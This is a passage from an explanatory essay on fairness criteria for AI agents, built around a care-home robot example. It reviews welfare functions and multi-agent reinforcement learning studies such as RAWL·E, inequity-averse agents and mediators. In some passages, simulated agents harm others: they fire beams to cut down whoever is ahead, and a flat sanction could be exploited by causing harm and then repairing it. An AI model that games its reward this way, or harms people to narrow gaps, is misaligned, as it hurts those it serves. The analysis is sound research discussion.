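The gaps in plan A are 4, 7 and 11, so G = 22 / (3 × 21) = 0.35.

| Criterion | A | B | C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 21 | 15 | 19 | A |
| Maximin | 1 | 5 | 4 | B |
| Nash welfare | 96 | 125 | 216 | C |
| Generalised Gini welfare | 4.57 | 5.00 | 5.29 | C |
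| Gini index (lower is more equal) | 0.35 | 0 | 0.18 | B |

The Gini index (G) would be a bad objective by itself, because a robot could reach a perfect 0 by giving everyone 1 point. Multiplying the average benefit by 1 − G avoids this problem. For three people, this product is a generalised Gini welfare function with weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, and it also ranks C first. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the generalised family includes this version.

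### Why the criteria disagree

The sum requires *comparable units*, so a point for Mohammed has to be worth the same as a point for Lien. Suppose the robot measures Lien's benefits on a scale ten times finer, so the plans become (12, 8, 10), (5, 5, 50) and (9, 6, 40). Nothing has changed for the residents, but the sum now ranks B first and maximin ranks A first. Nash welfare still ranks C first because every product is ten times larger. This matters for any agent that has to infer benefits from requests and reactions, which have no natural unit.

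*Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) draws on a classic result that which welfare functions are admissible depends on how far people's benefits can be compared. Maximin requires less comparability than the sum, because the robot only has to know who is worse off than whom, not by how much. Nash welfare requires no comparison between people at all. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) therefore objects to the common description of Nash welfare as a trade-off between fairness and efficiency, because trading one person's gain against another's assumes that the two are comparable.

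But Nash welfare depends on what counts as zero benefit for each person. If the robot counted the 10 points of care that Lien gets from staff anyway, the products for A, B and C would be 1,056, 375 and 756, and A would come first. The sum would rank the plans as before, since all three totals would rise by 10. A single zero also makes the whole product zero, however well everyone else does. Xu and colleagues therefore assume that benefits are positive, while Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, add 1 to each person's benefit in one of their tests. Even that small correction would move A above B here, since the original products would become 234, 216 and 350.

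Another remedy is to *normalise* benefits by dividing each person's benefit by the most they could get. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) compares this to giving each voter one vote. Mohammed's best result is 12, Ruth's 8 and Lien's 5, so plan C becomes (0.75, 0.75, 0.8), and both the sum and maximin now rank it first. But normalising assumes that everyone's best result matters equally, even if that result is a long walk for one person and a slightly warmer cup of tea for another.

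The rest of the disagreement comes from the *weight given to the worst-off*. Most economists who work on fairness accept the *Pigou–Dalton principle*, which holds that a distribution becomes more equitable when benefit moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one without reversing their order. If Mohammed gave Ruth 1 point in plan C, the result would be (8, 7, 4). Nash welfare would rise to 224 and the generalised Gini score to 5.43, but the sum and the minimum wouldn't change.

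The principle does not determine how much extra weight the worst-off should get. With weights of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, the generalised Gini function ranks B first, and with 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31 it ranks A first. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a different family, in which a single number p sets the balance:

W = [(u₁ᵖ + u₂ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

The power mean equals the average at p = 1, ranks plans as Nash welfare does near p = 0, and approaches the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. Plan A ranks first when p is above about 0.62, B when p is below about −4, and C in between. Choosing p is a moral judgement, which the formula can only apply consistently.

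### Fairness as an added term

Designers can add a fairness term to the agent's objective instead of replacing the objective with one of these formulas. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) does this for an agent that pays others to work for it. The agent maximises its own earnings plus λF, where F measures fairness and λ sets how much fairness counts. One version of F penalises the variance of everyone's wealth.

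The care-home robot could also maximise the sum of the three benefits minus λ times their variance. The variance is 20.67 for A, 0 for B and 4.22 for C. The robot would choose A if λ is below about 0.12, B if λ is above about 0.95, and C otherwise.

This is simple to program, but it has two defects that the earlier welfare formulas don't have. Variance grows with the square of the benefits, so if the robot recorded everyone's benefits in units ten times smaller, a λ of 0.5 would select B instead of C. A large λ also makes the agent wasteful. At λ = 0.7, it would rank (5, 5, 5) above (12, 5, 5), withholding 7 points from Mohammed even though nobody else could use them.

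### Sharing out things

When an agent divides up particular goods or tasks, designers can ask what each person thinks of their own share. A division is *proportional* if all n people value their share at no less than 1/n of what they think everything together is worth. It is *envy-free* if nobody would rather have someone else's share:

uᵢ(own share) ≥ uᵢ(j's share), for every pair of people i and j

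Suppose the robot has time for a trip to the shop, an hour of reading aloud and a walk. Mohammed values these at 5, 4 and 1, Ruth at 4, 5 and 1, and Lien at 2, 0 and 8. If the robot goes to the shop for Mohammed, reads to Ruth and walks with Lien, the division is envy-free. If it instead reads to Mohammed and goes to the shop for Ruth, Mohammed and Ruth each get 4 points out of 10. That is more than a third, so the division is still proportional, but the two now envy each other.

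Neither criterion compares one person's benefit with another's, so neither needs a common scale. To check for envy-freeness, an agent only needs to know how each person ranks the shares. But an envy-free division may not exist. If two residents want the armchair by the window, the only way to avoid envy is to leave it empty. Endriss describes ways of counting envious people or adding up their envy, so that an agent can try to reduce it. Adding up envy across people does require a common scale, however.

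### How people weigh inequality

Economists have also studied how much people care about fairness when their own money is at stake. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, proposed that some people dislike inequality and will give up money to reduce it. For person i,

Uᵢ = xᵢ − [α / (n − 1)] × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − [β / (n − 1)] × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

where xᵢ is what i gets, α is the weight on being behind others, β is the weight on being ahead of them, and each sum runs over all the other people. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α and lies between 0 and 1. They exclude a β of 1 or more because such a person would throw away a dollar merely to be less far ahead.

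In plan A, Mohammed is 4 points ahead of Ruth and 11 ahead of Lien, so the plan is worth 12 − 7.5β to him. Plan C is worth 9 − 4β to him, so he would prefer it to A only if β were above 3 / 3.5, or about 0.86. Within Fehr and Schmidt's limits, he would never rank B first.

Few people seem to care that much. In the distribution that Fehr and Schmidt fitted to earlier experiments, the highest β is 0.6. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates from 40 articles and found averages of 0.331 for β and 0.467 for α. If all three residents had these weights, Mohammed and Ruth would vote for plan A, and Lien would lose two votes to one.

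The formula helps to predict such a vote, but it can't show that the result is fair. It describes what people want for themselves, and it counts only the inequalities that involve them. Mohammed minds the gaps between himself and the others, but the gap between Ruth and Lien doesn't affect him. An agent that divides benefits among other people has to judge gaps like the one between Ruth and Lien. The averages also hide large differences between studies and between individuals. The model assumes that people mind being behind more than being ahead, but only 57 of 140 pairs of estimates showed this.

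### Equity, equality and need

All these criteria except the Fehr–Schmidt formula, which describes behaviour, rank results by who benefits and how much. People also ask who earned a benefit and who needs it. The social psychologist Morton Deutsch distinguished three principles for distributing benefits: *equity*, in proportion to people's contributions; *equality*, the same for everyone; and *need*, more for those who require more.

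Suppose the robot has 12 hours of help a week to divide among Mohammed, Ruth and Lien. They have contributed to a house project in the ratio 3:2:1, and they need 3, 3 and 12 hours respectively.

| Principle | Mohammed | Ruth | Lien |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Equality | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Need, in proportion | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Need, greatest first | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The last two rows reflect a question that the political philosopher David Miller raises in *Needs-Based Justice*: should the people with the greatest needs always have first claim on resources, or should everyone get a share in proportion to need? The robot's designers would have to choose, because the word "need" is compatible with either rule.

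Deutsch expected people to favour equity when the aim is to produce something, equality when the aim is to maintain pleasant relations, and need when the aim is to look after people. People may then choose equality for a different reason than they choose equity or need. For example, residents might split a cake evenly to avoid an argument, without thinking that justice requires it.

Experiments confirm that the setting affects how people divide things. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. Fehr and Schmidt report that most offers are between 40% and 50%, and almost none are below 20%. In market experiments, where several people compete to make a deal, they accept very unequal ones. Fehr and Schmidt explain both patterns with the same preferences. Someone who refuses an unequal deal in a market loses it to a competitor, so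 refusing doesn't make the result fairer.

Research on merit and luck gives more direct evidence that people change which fairness principle they apply. People generally accept more inequality when earnings reflect effort than when they come from chance, which fits a switch from equality to equity when contributions differ. However, the experiments usually involve money and strangers, so they reveal less about how people who live together respond to need.

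If people do switch between principles, then norms determine which principle suits an occasion. Residents may expect equal slices of cake, nursing time according to need, and first pick of the tomatoes for whoever watered them. A robot that handed out cake according to hours spent gardening would be met with the same silence as a visitor who sat in Ruth's chair. The robot could learn these norms as it learns others, with "by contribution", "equally" and "by need" as its candidate rules.

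### Taking turns

A series of unequal decisions can be fair as a whole. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) uses the example of two people who want to go out together, one to a film and the other to the ballet. Whoever chooses gets 2 points and the other gets 1. Over ten outings, the totals are 20 and 10 if the same person always chooses, but 15 each if they alternate, even though the points are unequal on every outing.

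A learning agent can miss this if its designers reward it for fairness one step at a time. If its reward on each outing is the smaller of the two people's benefits, it gets 1 point whoever chooses, so it has no reason to alternate. Over two outings, the smaller of the two people's totals is 3 if they take turns and 2 if they don't, but the agent's rewards add up to 2 either way. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that the welfare of people's expected totals can't be split into separate rewards for each step.

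To take turns, an agent has to remember whose turn it is. A standard policy responds only to the present situation, which looks the same whoever chose last time. Designers can solve this by adding a record of past benefits to the state. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi do this, as do Alamdari and colleagues. Tossing a coin each time also helps and needs no record. Siddique and colleagues show that policies that track past rewards can be fairer than those that ignore them, and that policies that make some random choices can be fairer than those that always make the same choice in the same situation.

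Designers also have to decide when to check for fairness. Alamdari and colleagues compare two plans for giving two countries 40,000 vaccine doses each over four months. In the first, country A gets 20,000 doses a month for two months, and then country B does. In the second, each country gets 10,000 a month. *Long-term fairness* depends only on the final totals, which are the same under both plans. *Periodic fairness* is assessed at regular intervals. If the score is the number of doses that the worse-off country has so far, added up over the four month-ends, the first plan gets 0 + 0 + 20,000 + 40,000 = 60,000 and the second gets 100,000. *Anytime fairness* is assessed after every step. Frequent checks make sense for vaccines because early doses save lives, but they would be excessive for choosing a television channel.

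A score for each date can also omit who was ahead. If the robot favours Ruth one week and Lien the next, each week looks unfair, and the two scores don't show that the unfairness balanced out. To see that it did, the agent has to track each person's benefits separately.

*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) points out that keeping that record perfectly makes learning harder, because the number of possible states grows without limit as time passes. It proposes that older benefits should count for less. If each benefit loses a tenth of its remaining weight every day, a person's running total can never exceed ten times the most they can get in one day. But at that rate, a benefit counts for only about 4% of its original value after 30 days, so a robot with this memory would give almost no weight to Lien having come last all through the previous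 winter.

A related problem arises when chance decides who benefits. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Ruth or Lien gets the armchair for a year, and the chair is worth 10 points. Each of them can expect 5 points, so maximin applied to *expected benefits* gives the toss a score of 5. But one of them will get nothing, so the *expected minimum* is 0. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* holds that fair treatment requires the first calculation, while *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* uses the second, which averages welfare over the possible results. The choice between them depends on whether a fair chance is itself a benefit, which can't be settled mathematically. If the residents tossed a coin every day, the results would tend to even out over the year and the two calculations would nearly agree.

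### Decisions about groups

Some fairness criteria compare groups instead of individuals. They apply to agents that make many yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to lend to someone or whether to check on someone at night. *Equal selection rates*, also called demographic parity, means the agent selects the same share of each group. *Equal error rates* means the agent makes each kind of mistake equally often in each group. *Calibration* means a given risk estimate corresponds to the same actual risk in each group.

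Designers often have to simplify these criteria. In a simulated lending test, Alamdari and colleagues penalise the difference in the number of loans two groups receive. Equal numbers of loans mean equal selection rates only if the groups are the same size.

Equal error rates and calibration generally conflict when the groups' *base rates* differ, that is, when the outcome is more common in one group. Suppose a care home has two wings with 100 residents each, and 50 residents in the east wing and 20 in the west wing will fall this year. The robot flags residents for extra checks, and in both wings it flags 80% of those who will fall. Calibration requires the same share of flagged residents to fall in each wing, so suppose that share is also 80%.

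| | East wing | West wing |
|---|---|---|
| Will fall | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged in total | 50 | 20 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

These figures follow from the assumptions, so better programming can't equalize the false-alarm rates while the rest stays fixed. To raise the west wing's rate to 20%, the robot would have to wrongly flag 16 people there, and then only half of its flags in that wing would be right. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. Otherwise, the designers have to decide which failure is worse. A false alarm that disturbs a resident's sleep for one night may matter less than a flag that nurses have learned to ignore. If a flag meant locking someone's door at night, though, the false alarms would be much harder to defend.

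## What happens when learning agents are given a fairness principle?

A fairness criterion can rank a list of plans, but an agent that learns by trial and error doesn't start with such a list. For the agent to treat others fairly, fairness has to affect what it learns. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this, mostly in simulated worlds where a few agents gather berries or apples.

### How RAWL·E agents learn

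*Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2025) presents RAWL·E, a design for agents that develop norms while trying to help whoever is worst off. This aim is the maximin principle of the philosopher John Rawls, after whom the design is named. RAWL·E uses an ethical principle because agents that learn only from existing behaviour may learn unjust norms.

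Each agent has three modules:

- The **ethics module** compares the lowest well-being of any agent before and after an action. It then produces a *self-directed sanction*, a reward or penalty that affects only the agent itself, like happiness at having helped or guilt at having failed to.
- The **interaction module** chooses actions. It is a deep Q-network, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, and it learns from the ordinary reward plus the sanction.
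- The **norms module** records the agent's behaviour as rules of the form "if the situation is this, do that". It scores each rule, regularly discards the weakest if it has too many, and counts a rule as a norm once 90% of the agents have adopted it.

The score of a rule is its *fitness*:

fitness = n × r × λ^η

where n is how often the agent has used the rule, r is the reward it got from doing so (including the sanction), η is the rule's age, and λ is a decay rate that makes old rules fade.

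In a society of four agents, the 90% threshold means that all four must adopt a rule, since three would be only 75%. In the published algorithm, the interaction module picks actions without using the norms, and no agent punishes another for breaking one. RAWL·E's norms are therefore closer to shared habits than to standards that a group enforces. The self-directed sanction makes the agents fairer, and the norms module records the resulting habits.

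The paper describes this sanction in two ways. In its equation, the agent receives a bonus when the minimum well-being rises and a penalty when it falls. In its table of rewards, the agent receives a bonus of 0.4 for improving the minimum and a penalty of 0.4 for not improving it, though according to the text, the penalty applies only if the agent could have improved the minimum and chose another action. Every agent's health falls slightly at each step, so under the equation an agent could be penalized even if it had no way to help.

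The rewards in the table show why RAWL·E agents share. An ordinary learner gets 1 point for eating a berry and 0.5 for throwing one to another agent, so eating earns more in the short run. A RAWL·E agent gets only 0.8 for eating, and if it eats when it could have helped the worst-off agent, the penalty reduces this to 0.4. If it throws that agent a berry instead, it gets 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9.

Woodgate and colleagues lowered the rewards for eating and finding berries so that the extra points RAWL·E agents receive would not give them an advantage. But this also makes selfish behaviour less attractive, so the two kinds of agent differ in more than the ethics module.

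### The berry harvests

The researchers tested their agents in two scenarios, each with four agents and 12 berries on a grid. In the *capabilities harvest*, tall agents can see only the berries in trees and short agents only those on the ground. In the *allotment harvest*, each agent can pick berries only in its own plot, and some plots grow more than others. In both scenarios, agents can throw berries to each other. An agent's well-being is the number of steps it has left to live, calculated from its health and the berries in its bag.

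A society of RAWL·E agents and a society of ordinary deep-Q learners each played 2,000 test games of up to 50 steps. The averages for the allotment harvest were:

| Measure | Ordinary learners | RAWL·E | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index of well-being | 0.20 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Minimum well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 | Yes |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 | Yes |
| Length of game, in steps | 47.36 | 48.19 | Yes |
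| Gini index of berries eaten | 0.14 | 0.06 | Yes |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 | No |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 | No |

(The paper's running text gives the ordinary learners' total well-being as 20.60, which is the table's figure for the berries that RAWL·E agents ate. The reported effect size fits 51.50.)

The worst-off agent's well-being rose by half, and total well-being also rose. The games lasted less than one step longer, which the researchers class as negligible. The gains were smaller in the capabilities harvest. Woodgate and colleagues report in the full version of the paper that minimum well-being there rose from 5.81 to 7.69 and the Gini index fell from 0.12 to 0.07. They suggest that agents got in each other's way in the smaller space.

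Ordinary learners also developed norms of throwing berries, but RAWL·E agents used theirs more. In the allotment harvest, RAWL·E agents used them 41.94 times on average, compared with 26.32 for ordinary learners. One of these norms was to throw a berry if the agent had high health and a medium number of berries and its neighbour's well-being was low. Another, from the capabilities harvest, was to throw a berry if the agent had high health. The researchers favour such general norms because they cover more circumstances, although this one doesn't depend on whether anyone needs the berry.

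These results are weaker evidence for maximin than they appear, because minimum well-being is very close to what the ethics module rewards. Since well-being includes uneaten berries, throwing one to the worst-off agent raises the minimum immediately, even if that agent never eats it. The number of berries eaten is a more independent measure. The agents ate more equal amounts, but neither the smallest amount nor the total rose significantly.

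The experiment also had only one baseline, ordinary learners that got a reward for throwing berries but had no other incentive to consider anyone's well-being. A module that rewarded agents for raising average well-being might have worked just as well, so without that comparison the improvement can't be credited to maximin in particular. The paper doesn't report separate training runs either, so the variation across the 2,000 games doesn't show how much results would vary if new agents were trained from scratch.

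The printed settings can't all be right either. An agent that starts with 5.0 units of health and loses 0.01 at each step would live for 500 steps without eating, so none could die within a 50-step game. But some games ended early, which happens only when all four agents have died. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to check the settings in the published code.

Finally, RAWL·E agents know everyone's well-being exactly. A care-home robot would have to estimate how Lien is doing, and she is the resident least able to tell it. Maximin is especially vulnerable to errors in these estimates because it depends on a single person's figure. If the robot overestimated Lien's well-being and concluded that Ruth was worst off, it would help Ruth instead.

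### Agents that dislike inequality

An older approach is to make agents dislike inequality. In 2018, Edward Hughes and colleagues built learning agents with the preferences that Fehr and Schmidt had proposed for people, which penalise an agent for having either less or more than others. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) describe this method in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* and test it again alongside newer ones.

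In a game that lasts many steps, each agent compares running totals of everyone's rewards, in which older rewards count for less. Suppose one agent's total is 6 and everyone else's is 2. Its average lead is 4, so if its weight on being ahead is 0.5, it loses 2 points at that step. If eating an apple earns only 1 point, the agent may do better to let the others eat.

One of the test games was Clean Up, in which agents earn 1 point for each apple they eat. Apples stop growing if the river gets too dirty, but cleaning it earns nothing. Mohamed and colleagues trained groups of five agents eight times with each method. The table shows the average number of apples per game for four of the methods:

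| Agents | Group's apples | Poorest agent's apples |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 248 | 5.4 |
| Benevolent, given others' rewards | 1,530 | 0 |
| Inequity-averse, given others' rewards | 964 | 95.9 |
| Inequity-averse, estimating others' rewards and prospects | 1,353 | 251.5 |

The benevolent agents received a bonus that grew with the others' average reward. They produced the most apples by splitting into eaters and cleaners. The two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest ate nothing for the whole game. Inequity-averse agents that received the others' rewards produced about a third fewer apples but shared them more equally.

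The same preference had the opposite effect in another game, Commons Harvest, where seven agents share apple patches that regrow only if some apples remain. An agent can fire a beam that takes 1 point from itself and 50 from its target. Groups of inequity-averse agents that saw the others' rewards averaged −1,935 points, against 211 for self-interested agents. The average varied so widely between training runs that its exact size is unreliable, but only the beam could have made it negative.

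An agent penalized for being behind can reduce the gap by earning more or by hurting whoever is ahead, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the two. A care-home robot shouldn't consider spoiling Ruth's afternoon to make Lien's look better, so a designer might keep the penalty for being ahead and leave out the penalty for being behind.

### Estimating how others are doing

Agents in most of these experiments can read one another's rewards, which people and robots in the real world can't do. Mohamed and colleagues propose a method that needs only the others' observations and actions during training. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then applies the same predictor to everyone else. If an agent has learned that eating an apple earns 1 point, it credits another agent with 1 point for eating one.

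In the most successful version for Clean Up, each agent also estimates what it would expect to earn in future in another agent's position. Without this look-ahead, an agent that has just cleaned the river seems poor, even though apples will soon grow for it, and agents that strongly dislike being ahead stop eating. With the look-ahead, each of the five agents took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning.

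These agents did better than inequity-averse agents that received the true rewards, probably because they considered everyone's prospects as well as their past rewards. The agents with true rewards had no such look-ahead, and adding it to the estimating agents roughly doubled the number of apples they produced.

The look-ahead can also harm cooperation. When agents could see only the part of the map around them, inequity aversion stopped working, and removing the look-ahead partly restored cooperation. Adding it to agents with true rewards ruined their cooperation. An agent's estimate of a position was unreliable when it was based on a small view of a different part of the map.

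The method also assumes that everyone values the same things. In another test, two of the five agents valued each apple at 2 points instead of 1. They ate about as many apples as the others, so they got about twice the reward. A robot that used its own rewards to judge Ruth's morning could not know that she dislikes surprises.

Agents needed a record of earlier games to learn to share an unpleasant job. In the game Escape Room, three of five agents have to pull a lever and lose 1 point each so that the other two can leave and earn 10 each. The agents learned to do this, but the same three pulled the lever every time. Mohamed and colleagues then gave each agent a record of everyone's estimated earnings in earlier games and reduced an agent's gains if it had been ahead. The worst-off agent's average rose from −1 to 1.27, while the group's total fell by almost a quarter, from the maximum of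 17 to about 13.

Agents can produce equal results without caring about fairness. In Commons Harvest, Mohamed and colleagues included a control group in which agents ignored the others and received only their own reward, on a different scale. This group had the highest minimum and the highest Nash welfare. Results for small groups may also not hold for larger ones. When the researchers increased the number of agents in Commons Harvest from seven to nine, cooperation collapsed under nearly every method that gave agents a concern for others.

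### Replacing the total with a fair objective

Instead of adding a penalty for inequality, designers can change how each agent values everyone's results. Xu and colleagues have agent i maximise the average over starting positions of

log Vᵢ + α × (sum of log Vⱼ over all the other agents j)

where V is an agent's expected long-run reward and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on other agents. With α = 1, every agent tries to maximise Nash welfare, because adding logarithms ranks outcomes in the same way as multiplying the rewards. The logarithm makes gains count more for those who have little. If an agent expects 2 apples, a third adds 0.41 to the objective, but if it expects 20, one more adds only 0.05.

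The same feature helps in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, while a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with 1. If players add α times the other's points to their own, cooperation is stable only when α is at least 0.5. With logarithms, the condition that Xu and colleagues derive is

α ≥ (log 4 − log 3) / (log 3 − log 1) = 0.26

A player therefore needs less concern for others, because reducing someone from 3 points to 1 takes away two thirds of what they had.

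In a version of Clean Up with seven agents, groups with this objective and α = 1 ate about 120 apples per game by the end of training. Groups that maximised the total ate about 40, and only two of their agents learned to harvest, giving a Gini index near 0.8.

The agents trying to maximise the total produced a smaller one, probably because they failed to learn their objective. Each agent received credit for the others' apples whatever it did, so it could hardly tell which of its actions had helped. Xu and colleagues note that newer learning algorithms might improve the utilitarian result, and that seven agents put too little pressure on the apple supply to create real scarcity.

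Xu and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that fair objectives generally raise output. In the Clean Up experiment by Mohamed and colleagues, benevolent agents produced more than any inequity-averse group. But both studies show that rewarding agents for others' gains can leave some of them cleaning permanently. Too much concern for others can also hinder learning. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, agents with the fair objective collected the most apples at α = 0.7 and the fewest at α = 1.

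### Leaving fairness to a mediator

Agents may belong to different companies, none of which wants to change its agent's goals. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi therefore keep the agents selfish and give the fairness principle to a *mediator*, a separate learning program that decides which agent leads at each step.

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, a leader who cooperates gets 2 points and the follower gets 1. A leader who defects gets 3 and the follower loses 2. Over four steps, two agents that take turns leading get 6 points each if they cooperate when they lead, but only 2 each if they defect. If one agent always leads and defects, it gets 12 and the other loses 8. Taking turns prevents the worst inequality, but the agents also need a reason to cooperate when they lead.

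The mediator gives leaders an incentive to be fair by giving fair leaders more chances to lead. It keeps a record of every agent's rewards and picks leaders to raise the lowest reward. This incentive disappears at the last step, when there are no more chances to lead, so the mediator can also threaten to transfer points from one agent to another at the end of the game. If the leader behaves well, the mediator transfers nothing.

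Dodwadmath and Maghsudi compared this system with a fixed leader, strict alternation and voting, using two and four agents and five training runs. In a game of chicken, two agents can each get 6 points a step if the leader brakes, for a total of 24 each over four steps. The mediator achieved this result, which is the best possible, and came close to the best possible result in the prisoner's dilemma. In a harder game, agents could collect resources that gave the leader 5 points and the follower 1, or resources that gave both 4. When every agent preferred an unequal resource, only the full mediator consistently got leaders to choose the equal one.

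A care home with robots from several suppliers could use a mediator to decide which robot uses the lift first, but the mediator would have to know how much each robot gained, and the suppliers would have to accept its penalties. The experiments also assume that followers respond to a leader in a simple way that everyone knows in advance. Real followers might refuse to cooperate, or report being worse off than they are to get more turns.

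### Reward, constraint or priority

When fairness is one part of an agent's reward, a large enough private gain can outweigh it. A RAWL·E agent gets 0.9 points for throwing a berry to the worst-off agent. If it eats instead, it gets the reward for eating minus 0.4, so the selfish action scores higher once eating is worth more than 1.3 points. Woodgate and colleagues acknowledge the underlying problem that a single scale allows implicit comparisons between different objectives.

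A flat sanction also lets an agent gain points by doing harm and then repairing it in smaller steps. If an action lowers the minimum by 30 units, the agent loses at most 0.4 points. If it then repairs the damage in three steps of 10 units, it gains 0.4 each time and ends up 0.8 points ahead, though nobody is better off than before. The paper doesn't report this behaviour, and one action can't do so much damage in the berry games. Where one action can, making the sanction proportional to the change in the minimum would remove the gain.

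Designers can instead make fairness a *constraint*, which rules out plans that leave anyone below a certain level, or a *priority*, which ranks plans by fairness first and uses other goals only to break ties. For example, among the care-home robot's three plans for the afternoon, plan A gives residents a total of 21 points but leaves Lien with 1. Plan B totals 15 and gives everyone 5, while plan C totals 19 and gives the worst-off resident 4. Suppose the robot's task reward equals a plan's total points, and the manager offers a 20-point bonus for plan A because it impresses visitors.

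| Method | Choice before the bonus | Choice after the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Reward: add the worst-off resident's benefit to the task reward | C (23 points) | A (42 points) |
| Constraint: maximise the task reward with nobody below 3 | C | C |
| Priority: help the worst-off first, then maximise the task reward | B | B |

The bonus changes the robot's choice only when fairness is part of the reward. Increasing the weight on fairness would prevent this change, but a larger bonus would cause it again. Alcaraz warned of the same problem with fixed penalties for breaking norms.

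A constraint needs a numerical threshold that someone has to justify. With a floor of 3, the robot has no reason to prefer giving Lien 4 points over 3. No plan meets a floor of 6, so the robot would need a fallback. A learning agent may also satisfy a constraint only on average. If the floor applies to expected benefits, the robot could give Lien nothing one day and 6 points the next.

With a strict priority, designers don't have to choose a floor, but the agent will give up any amount of benefit to others for the smallest gain to the worst-off. It would prefer a plan that gave everyone 5.1 points to one that gave Lien 5 and the others 50 each, even though a difference of 0.1 might be an error in a learning agent's estimates. Designers can reduce this problem by treating small differences as ties. If the robot ignored differences of up to 1 point in the worst-off resident's benefit, B and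 C would tie on fairness and it would choose C for its higher total.

The methods can also be combined. Woodgate and colleagues suggest rewarding ethical behaviour while explicitly preventing unethical outcomes. In the care home, constraints could stop the robot from neglecting meals, medicines or call bells to earn a bonus, while a shaped reward guided how it divides its free time. None of the berry or apple experiments compared this combination with a shaped reward alone, so the case for it over RAWL·E's simpler design still rests on argument.

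## What should an agent do when norms are unjust or people disagree?

Suppose the care-home robot has established that serving Lien last is a norm and not just a habit. All the staff do it, the other residents approve, and the cook scolded a new colleague who started with Lien. The first person served gets a hot meal worth 3 points, the second gets 2 and the third gets 1. Over three dinners, Mohammed gets 9 points, Ruth 6 and Lien 3. If they took turns, each would get 6.

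A robot that learned the house's norms perfectly would serve Lien last, but that doesn't mean it should. What people do or approve of does not by itself show what is right, a problem known as the *is-ought gap*. To conclude what the robot ought to do from facts about the staff, its designers need a further premise, such as "one ought to do whatever the group approves of". That premise is itself a moral claim, and anyone who thinks the staff are wrong will reject it. Likewise, if the staff dropped the norm, that wouldn't prove it had been unjust.

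Gabriel points out that designers still have to make moral judgments when a machine learns morality from examples. If the machine imitates a good person, they must decide who is good. If it learns from a large body of behaviour, they must decide whose behaviour to include. If they test many agents and keep the most moral, they need a way to rank them. Four approaches to alignment each provide a different moral premise for these judgments.

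### Joining the group's order

One approach extends Hadfield and Weingast's theory of normative social order to AI agents. Its supporters want an agent to predict what its community will punish, and to follow the community's classifications of acceptable behavior even when it could violate them without being punished. They also want the agent to help enforce norms, for example by refusing to deal with a firm that ignores court orders. On this view, the group's classification institutions are responsible for changing the norms.

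Agents would need to consult those institutions as quickly as they act. Supporters suggest that the authorities that now vouch for a website's identity could also certify that an agent meets a standard of behaviour, and that reputation systems like those of online marketplaces could record its conduct. They also propose new "model specification institutions", in which a democratically chosen assembly or panel, not selected by AI companies, would write a standard, supply example judgments for training, and answer agents' questions as they arise. For example, a purchasing agent could ask whether a politician's complaint that a supplier had opposed his re-election is a reason to drop that supplier. Hard cases could go to a human jury, or to a program that predicts the jury's verdict and is regularly checked against real verdicts.

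A stable order can still oppress people like Lien, whose help isn't needed to enforce it. One proposed measure of compliance doesn't account for this, because it only counts how many more punishable actions an agent takes than the group's stable pattern would involve. A robot that served Lien last would get a perfect score, and one that took turns would score worse every day.

Supporters reply that legal institutions let a group change its norms without losing its order. Some countries, for example, once let businesses turn away customers because of their race and now forbid it. Supporters also have in mind a democratic order, whose members control the institutions and count as equals. They borrow Adam Smith's idea of an impartial spectator, an imagined observer who judges whether conduct deserves blame even if nobody blames it. With this reply they concede much of the objection, because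 even a stable order can fail to meet the standards of equality and deserved blame. The reply is also little immediate help to Lien if the residents' committee meets without an interpreter.

### Judging norms by a principle

Another approach is to judge norms by an independent principle, as Woodgate and Ajmeri do with maximin in RAWL·E. Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson argue that ethical principles come from reasoning, while observation supplies the facts to which they apply. The robot could observe that Lien's soup is cold when it arrives, but it would need a principle to conclude that this is unfair.

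Which of the usual principles the robot uses hardly matters for the serving order. Maximin, Nash welfare and the Gini index all favour taking turns, and the total is 18 points either way, so none of these criteria favours the present order. But the same criteria disagreed about how the robot should spend its free afternoon, so somebody has to choose between them in that case.

Gabriel argues that even someone who had found the true moral theory could not expect to persuade everyone else with evidence and reason. Building that theory into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reasonably reject it.

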